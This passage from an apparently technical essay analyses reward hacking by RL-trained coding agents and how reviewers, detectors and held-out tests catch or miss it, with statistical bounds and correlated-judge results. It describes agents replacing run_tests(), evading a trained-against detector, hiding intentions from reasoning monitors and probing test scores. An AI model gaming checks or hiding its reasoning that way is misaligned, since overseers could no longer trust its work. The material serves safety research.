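
In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained the agent with a penalty from a simple detector based on the words in the code. By step 240, the detector's AUROC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually scored hacks as less suspicious than honest work. Cheating was back to 46% of passing solutions. The activation detector, which was not used in that training, flagged 96% of the hacks.

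The LeetCode results are less encouraging. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges that had no influence on training fell by 30% to 34%. All four judges read the same responses with the same prompt, so they probably shared weaknesses. The activation detector read different evidence from the word-based one, which may be why it stayed accurate. If so, a detector that reads activations, the full trajectory or the results of hidden tests would be a better reserved reviewer than a second language model with the same prompt, but no experiment here compares these options directly.

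Reflection AI monitors Beam's written reasoning for signs of an intention to hack, but does not reward or penalise the reasoning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* cites earlier research in which penalising suspicious reasoning taught a model to hide its intentions while the hacking continued.

If developers keep a reviewer out of training, any hack that only that reviewer can detect still earns reward, and rewarded hacks spread quickly. All the unmonitored runs on the standard LeetCode problems ended in hacking. A developer who allows this in order to keep the measurement clean can measure the hacking accurately but still ends up with a bad model. Earlier research also found that models can progress from simple hacks to more serious ones.

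The developer can often avoid this choice by fixing the environment. If the reserved reviewer reports that the model is replacing run_tests(), the developer can run the real tests where the model cannot reach them, which removes the reward for every version of that hack. The developer then uses the reviewer's finding to change the environment once, instead of adjusting the reward on thousands of attempts. The reviewer still gradually becomes less independent if the developer restarts training until it stops flagging problems, or picks the candidate with the fewest flags from a large number.

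It is hard to write a test for flattery or for every invented fact, so leaving a capable reviewer out of the reward would do more harm with these loopholes than with ones a test can close. The developer should train against the reviewer, set to high recall, and have people check a sample of the finished model's responses, including some that the reviewer approved.

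## Whether a reviewer's approval can certify generalisation

Developers who rely on a reviewer usually infer that an artifact will work on new tasks because the reviewer found no overfitting. This inference can fail even if training has not weakened the reviewer. The reviewer may have missed a fault, or the artifact may have none of the faults on the reviewer's list and still fail on new tasks.

Suppose a maze program searches correctly but calls itself for every square it enters. It solves all 50 small mazes but runs out of memory on a maze with a million squares. It contains no stored answers or shortcuts, so a reviewer that catches every case of overfitting would still approve it. SpecBench describes a real case of this kind, a database program whose features worked separately but not together.

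Approval would still be useful evidence if approved artifacts usually worked on new tasks and rejected ones usually didn't. In Anthropic's second study, all ten winning methods passed review and then beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. With only ten methods, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, and the rate could be higher because the benchmark also helped choose the methods. The system never scored the methods that the reviewers rejected, so we can't tell whether approved methods generalise better than rejected ones.

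### Picking the best of the approved candidates

Approval is weaker evidence for the winner of a search than for a typical approved artifact. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 artifacts are hacks, and the reviewer has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. On average it approves 933 artifacts, only two of which are hacks, so a developer who picked an approved artifact at random would almost certainly get honest work.

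But developers pick the highest score. If the reviewer misses each hack with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

If hacks also score higher than honest work, the winner is a hack 88% of the time, although 99.8% of the approved artifacts are honest. To bring the 88% down to 5%, the reviewer would need a recall of 99.7%. With 200 hacks among the candidates, it would need 99.97%, so the required recall rises as a longer search produces more hacks.

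If all 20 hacks use the same trick, and the reviewer recognises it either every time or never, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 10%. When one does get through, however, all 20 do. The risk is also lower because some hacks fail even the visible tests, as several in EvilGenie did.

### What a held-out test guarantees

A held-out test can reveal overfitting that nobody recognises in the code. Suppose a developer finishes an artifact and then runs it on $m$ new tasks, drawn independently from one source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how much luck can flatter the result. The probability that the measured success rate exceeds the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$. Setting this equal to a small $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, true performance falls short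 of measured performance by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 200 tasks and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 8.7 percentage points. At 95% confidence, an artifact that solves 80% of the 200 tasks would therefore solve at least 71.3% of all tasks from that source.

If the developer runs $k$ artifacts on the same tasks and keeps the best, any of them could have scored well by chance. So the probability of a misleading result is up to $k$ times as large, and $\ln(k/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the formula.

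| Held-out tasks | One artifact | Best of 100 artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.3 points | 27.6 points |
| 200 | 8.7 points | 13.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 6.2 points |

These are worst-case limits. If 100 independent artifacts each had a true success rate of 80%, the best of them would typically score about 87% on 200 tasks, overstating its true rate by about 7 points.

A reviewer can reject some artifacts before the test, but this barely changes the guarantee. Rejecting 90 of 100 lowers the limit from 13.8 points to 11.5, and rejecting 90 at random would lower it by the same amount. Good screening may well raise the quality of the remaining artifacts, but the formula does not account for that.

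The guarantee covers only tasks from the source that supplied the test. A harness that exploits LiveMath's telltale option would pass, and the guarantee would still hold for questions written the same way. The tasks must also be independent. If a benchmark's 200 tasks are 20 templates with ten near-identical variants each, the evidence is closer to that from 20 independent tasks, for which the limit for one artifact is 27 points.

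### Reusing the same test tasks

The limit for $k$ candidates assumes that the developer fixes all of them before seeing any results. But in harness evolution, the proposer reads the scores before it writes the next version, so each new version depends on the tasks that will measure it.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how far reusing held-out data can distort a result. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin flip, and split them into a training half and a held-out half. A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both halves, although its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random. If the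 classifier had been fixed in advance, a test on 10,000 examples would have overstated its accuracy by more than 1.2 points no more than 5% of the time.

Someone who sees only total scores can do much the same. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that got at least half right, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. On 200 yes-or-no mazes, the vote would score about 65% after 100 random submissions and about 79% after 400, although the attacker has learned nothing about mazes. The score after 100 submissions is about 15 points above chance, which exceeds the 13.8 points allowed for 100 fixed candidates. The overstatement in this attack grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/m}$, compared with $\sqrt{\ln k/m}$ for candidates fixed in advance.

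Both papers address this by limiting what the test reveals. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout compares the training score with the held-out score. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and it stops returning scores after it has done this a fixed number of times. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the overfitting. Blum and Hardt's Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best.

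People's ordinary reuse of test data has caused less overfitting than the theory allows. In a Kaggle competition with 1,785 scored submissions, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting to the public leaderboard. They suggest that people who only check whether a new attempt clearly beats their best one behave much like the Ladder. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) describes a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that also found little overfitting. Models did worse on rebuilt versions of two famous image test sets, but so did models older than one of the original sets, which suggests that the new images were harder.

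Coding agents may do more damage than people because they can submit far more often and plan their submissions to extract information, as some did in Anthropic's first study. A reviewer with the full log can count the attempts, including lucky re-runs of the same model. This count gives the developer the $k$ for the formula, but the formula still assumes that no attempt depended on earlier scores.

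### Counting the bits in an artifact

A related bound needs no held-out tasks and allows any amount of looking at the scores. It depends on the length of the artifact. There are $2^L$ possible files of $L$ bits, and the developer can treat all of them as candidates fixed in advance. With $k = 2^L$, the same formula applies to the $n$ tasks that the agent learned from:

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

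The bound holds however the agent searched, because it already covers every file the agent could have written. For a 100-bit artifact learned from 1,000 tasks, true performance is at most 19 percentage points below the training score, with 95% confidence.

This is because memorised answers take up space. A table of 1,000 yes-or-no answers needs about 1,000 bits, so a 100-bit artifact cannot hold it. For a 1,000-bit artifact the limit is 59 points, which is no help when guessing gets half the answers right. Memorised answers take up space whether the artifact stores them as values, as paraphrases or as thresholds in its code, so nobody has to recognise them. But a benchmark-specific shortcut, such as a rule that checks the squares around the exit, takes very few bits, and the bound correctly implies that it will keep working on mazes from the same source.

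Most real artifacts are far too long for the bound to be useful. A 10-kilobyte file has 80,000 bits, and with 1,000 tasks the formula gives a bound of more than 500 points, which is too large to be informative. Lowering the bound back to 19 points would take about 770,000 tasks.

A better code can shorten the description. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model as the code, so a prompt made of likely words counts as shorter than one made of random words. The prompts described each category to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the researchers guaranteed an error rate of at most 32%, within about 6 points of the rate they measured. The best comparable earlier bound on an ImageNet classifier's error was 93%.

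But ImageNet has over a million training images, while an agent that rewrites a harness may learn from 50 tasks. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that such bounds can become useless with so little data unless the code already favours good prompts. A developer may use data to choose the code, but must then leave that data out of the bound or correct for its influence.

### Why the code must come before the tasks

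The bound holds only if the developer lists every possible artifact and its code before drawing the tasks. Suppose a developer instead collects 1,000 tasks and then invents a code in which the single bit "1" stands for a complete table of the answers to those tasks. The artifact is now one bit long, so the formula wrongly limits the loss on new tasks to 4.3 points, although the table is useless on them.

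Arora and Zhang make the condition concrete with an imaginary referee who fell asleep when the test set was created, and who knows everything about the field up to then and nothing since. The length of an artifact is the number of bits this referee needs to reproduce it. The description of an ImageNet model can say "train with momentum 0.9" without explaining momentum, because that technique is older than ImageNet. It would have to explain batch normalization in full, because that technique came later and may have become popular by doing well on test sets like ImageNet.

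Measured this way, describing the image classifier ResNet-152 takes only 426 bits if the referee already knows AlexNet, an earlier model that probably did not depend on the test set. ResNet-152's error on 50,000 test images was 4.49%, and Arora and Zhang's version of the bound puts its true error below 7.39%. If the description must also include the parts inherited from AlexNet, it grows to 729 bits and the limit rises to 8.49%.

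A language model that has trained on the test answers cannot serve as this referee. If a developer measures length by how predictable the model finds the text, a file of leaked answers will count as short. The same problem arises when the model carries out the artifact's instructions. The line "recall the published answer to this question" has 44 characters, or about 44 bits at the one bit per character that Arora and Zhang assume for English. With 1,000 tasks, the formula would limit the loss on new questions to about 13 points, but a model that has memorised the benchmark could lose far more, because the 44 bits don't include the answers stored in its weights.

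The remedy is to use tasks created after the model's training data ends. A reviewer that receives only the artifact can't check whether the tasks are newer than the training data, but one that also knows both dates can at least flag the problem.

### Programs proposed by a language model

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple form of learning in which a language model proposes programs and the best is selected using held-out examples. Each of the 13 tasks has a hidden rule for labelling strings of bits, strings of digits, or graphs. In one task, the label depends on whether a number is prime. In another, it depends on whether ten unknown positions in a string of 100 bits contain an odd number of ones. The researchers gave the model 100 labelled examples and let it write up to five Python programs. They ran the programs on 100 validation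 examples, kept the best, and tested it on 10,000 more. The model never saw the validation results, so the programs were independent of the examples used to choose between them.

With GPT-5-Thinking and access to tools, the selected program scored 100% on 10 of the 13 tasks, and 96.9% and 80.6% on two others. It did no better than chance on the last task, which depends on the cryptographic function SHA-256. Small neural networks trained on the same 200 examples scored close to chance on most of the tasks.

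The validation and test examples, rather than the length of the programs, justify confidence in these results. Even a 100-character program takes about 700 bits, which is far too many for a useful bound from 100 training examples. If the best of five programs gets all 100 validation examples right, the general formula puts its true accuracy at 85% or higher, and a tighter version for perfect scores raises that minimum to 95.5%. The test on 10,000 examples then removes nearly all the remaining doubt, at least for inputs of the same kind.

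No language model reviewed the programs for overfitting, or needed to. Singhal and colleagues note that the language model only has to propose a good program reasonably often. They also limit their claim to small amounts of data and highly structured rules. Most of the tasks have an exact solution that fits in a short program, but answering customers or repairing a large codebase rarely does.

Another experiment used strings of length 10 for learning and strings of length up to 100 for testing. Programs that checked for a fixed pattern, or for an odd number of ones in three positions, remained perfectly accurate, while the trained networks' accuracy fell towards 50%. No number of validation examples of length 10 could have guaranteed the programs' accuracy on longer strings, because those strings come from a different distribution. Reading the code does give a reason to expect that accuracy,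 if the code handles every length in the same way.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Using several reviewers can strengthen an approval. If a second reviewer also misses 10% of hacks, independently of the first, each hack has a 1% chance of getting past both. The chance that at least one of the 20 hacks in the earlier example gets past review then falls from 88% to 18%.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, however. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If two reviewers each miss a share $q$ of hacks and their misses have correlation $\rho$, both miss a given hack with probability

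$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.21$, this is 2.9%, and at least one of 20 hacks goes undetected 44% of the time. Hossain and colleagues calculate that their ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The judges' errors were more strongly correlated among the more accurate frontier models, even those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

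Better models may not make reviewers' errors less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge beat the panel because the majority vote diluted its verdicts with weaker and largely redundant ones. These studies measured ordinary judging and question answering, so reviewers' failures to detect overfitting could be more or less correlated than the errors reported there. To estimate that correlation, a developer would need labelled examples of both hacks and honest work.

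*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, extends the problem to whole programmes of research. It considers a plan in which AI agents do the research meant to show that the next, more capable AI system is safe. It argues that the result could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much of this research requires judgements that people systematically get wrong, such as how much a test of honesty reveals about behaviour outside the test. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers then leaves mainly the errors those reviewers miss.

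The central example involves ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system is safe. If the evidence is independent, the combined case is strong. But all ten may assume the same theory of how such systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten fail. Results can also depend on each other because they come from agents with the same weights and training data, reviewers with the same biases, or studies with the same methods. This dependence can be hard to detect, because it can exist across a group of results even when no two of them are correlated.

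Suppose a reviewer is ten times as likely to approve an honest artifact as an overfitted one. Ten independent approvals would then raise the odds that an artifact is honest by a factor of ten billion. But if one overfitted artifact in 20 is of a kind that every reviewer misses, no number of approvals can raise those odds by more than a factor of 20.

Sensible developers may already distrust automated reviews and discount them. They would then have weak evidence, which is a smaller problem than false confidence. But to discount correctly, they need to know how often the reviewers fail together, and they can't learn this from the approvals. How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer can release a maze program, watch it fail and repair it. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with systems whose first failure could be catastrophic, so later experience can't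 correct the assessment in time.

### Evidence that a score cannot provide

The best argument for reviewers is that they can explain why a score is high. The maze program that searches and the one that checks the squares around the exit could both solve 200 out of 200 held-out mazes from the original generator, which would give them the same statistical guarantee. A reviewer that reads the code can see that the second program depends on walled-in exits and predict that it will fail on mazes blocked in the middle.

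Singhal and colleagues describe a case in which the explanation of a program gives a reason to trust it. GPT-5-Thinking was given 100 labelled numbers, each 100 digits long. It first tried rules about the digits, then rules about remainders, and finally wrote a Miller–Rabin test, a well-known method for recognising primes. Someone who recognises the method has good reason to expect it to work on 200-digit numbers, given enough computing time. The examples alone could not support that expectation, since they all had 100 digits.

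In this kind of approval, the reviewer identifies the mechanism behind the score and the conditions under which it works, rather than merely finding no faults. For a short program, this can amount to a proof. For example, a standard search that visits every reachable square gives the right answer for any finite maze if the code is correct and the computer has enough memory. Checking those conditions would also expose the program that runs out of memory.

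A reviewer can rarely reach so firm a conclusion about prompts or model weights, because their effect depends on a model whose behaviour nobody can work out by reading. Wahi's Teacher, for example, approved several edits that lowered the score. A plausible explanation can also be wrong. A reviewer would probably have credited the OfficeQA harness's gain to careful handling of units, but the gain depended on the format of the search results.

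A developer can guard against this by testing what the explanation predicts. If the reviewer reports that a maze program depends on walled-in exits, the developer can generate 200 mazes that are blocked elsewhere and run the program on them. The same mazes can also test a report that the program performs a genuine search. If the program gets 95% of them right, its true accuracy on mazes of this kind is at least 86.3%, at 95% confidence, whether or not the reviewer understood the code.
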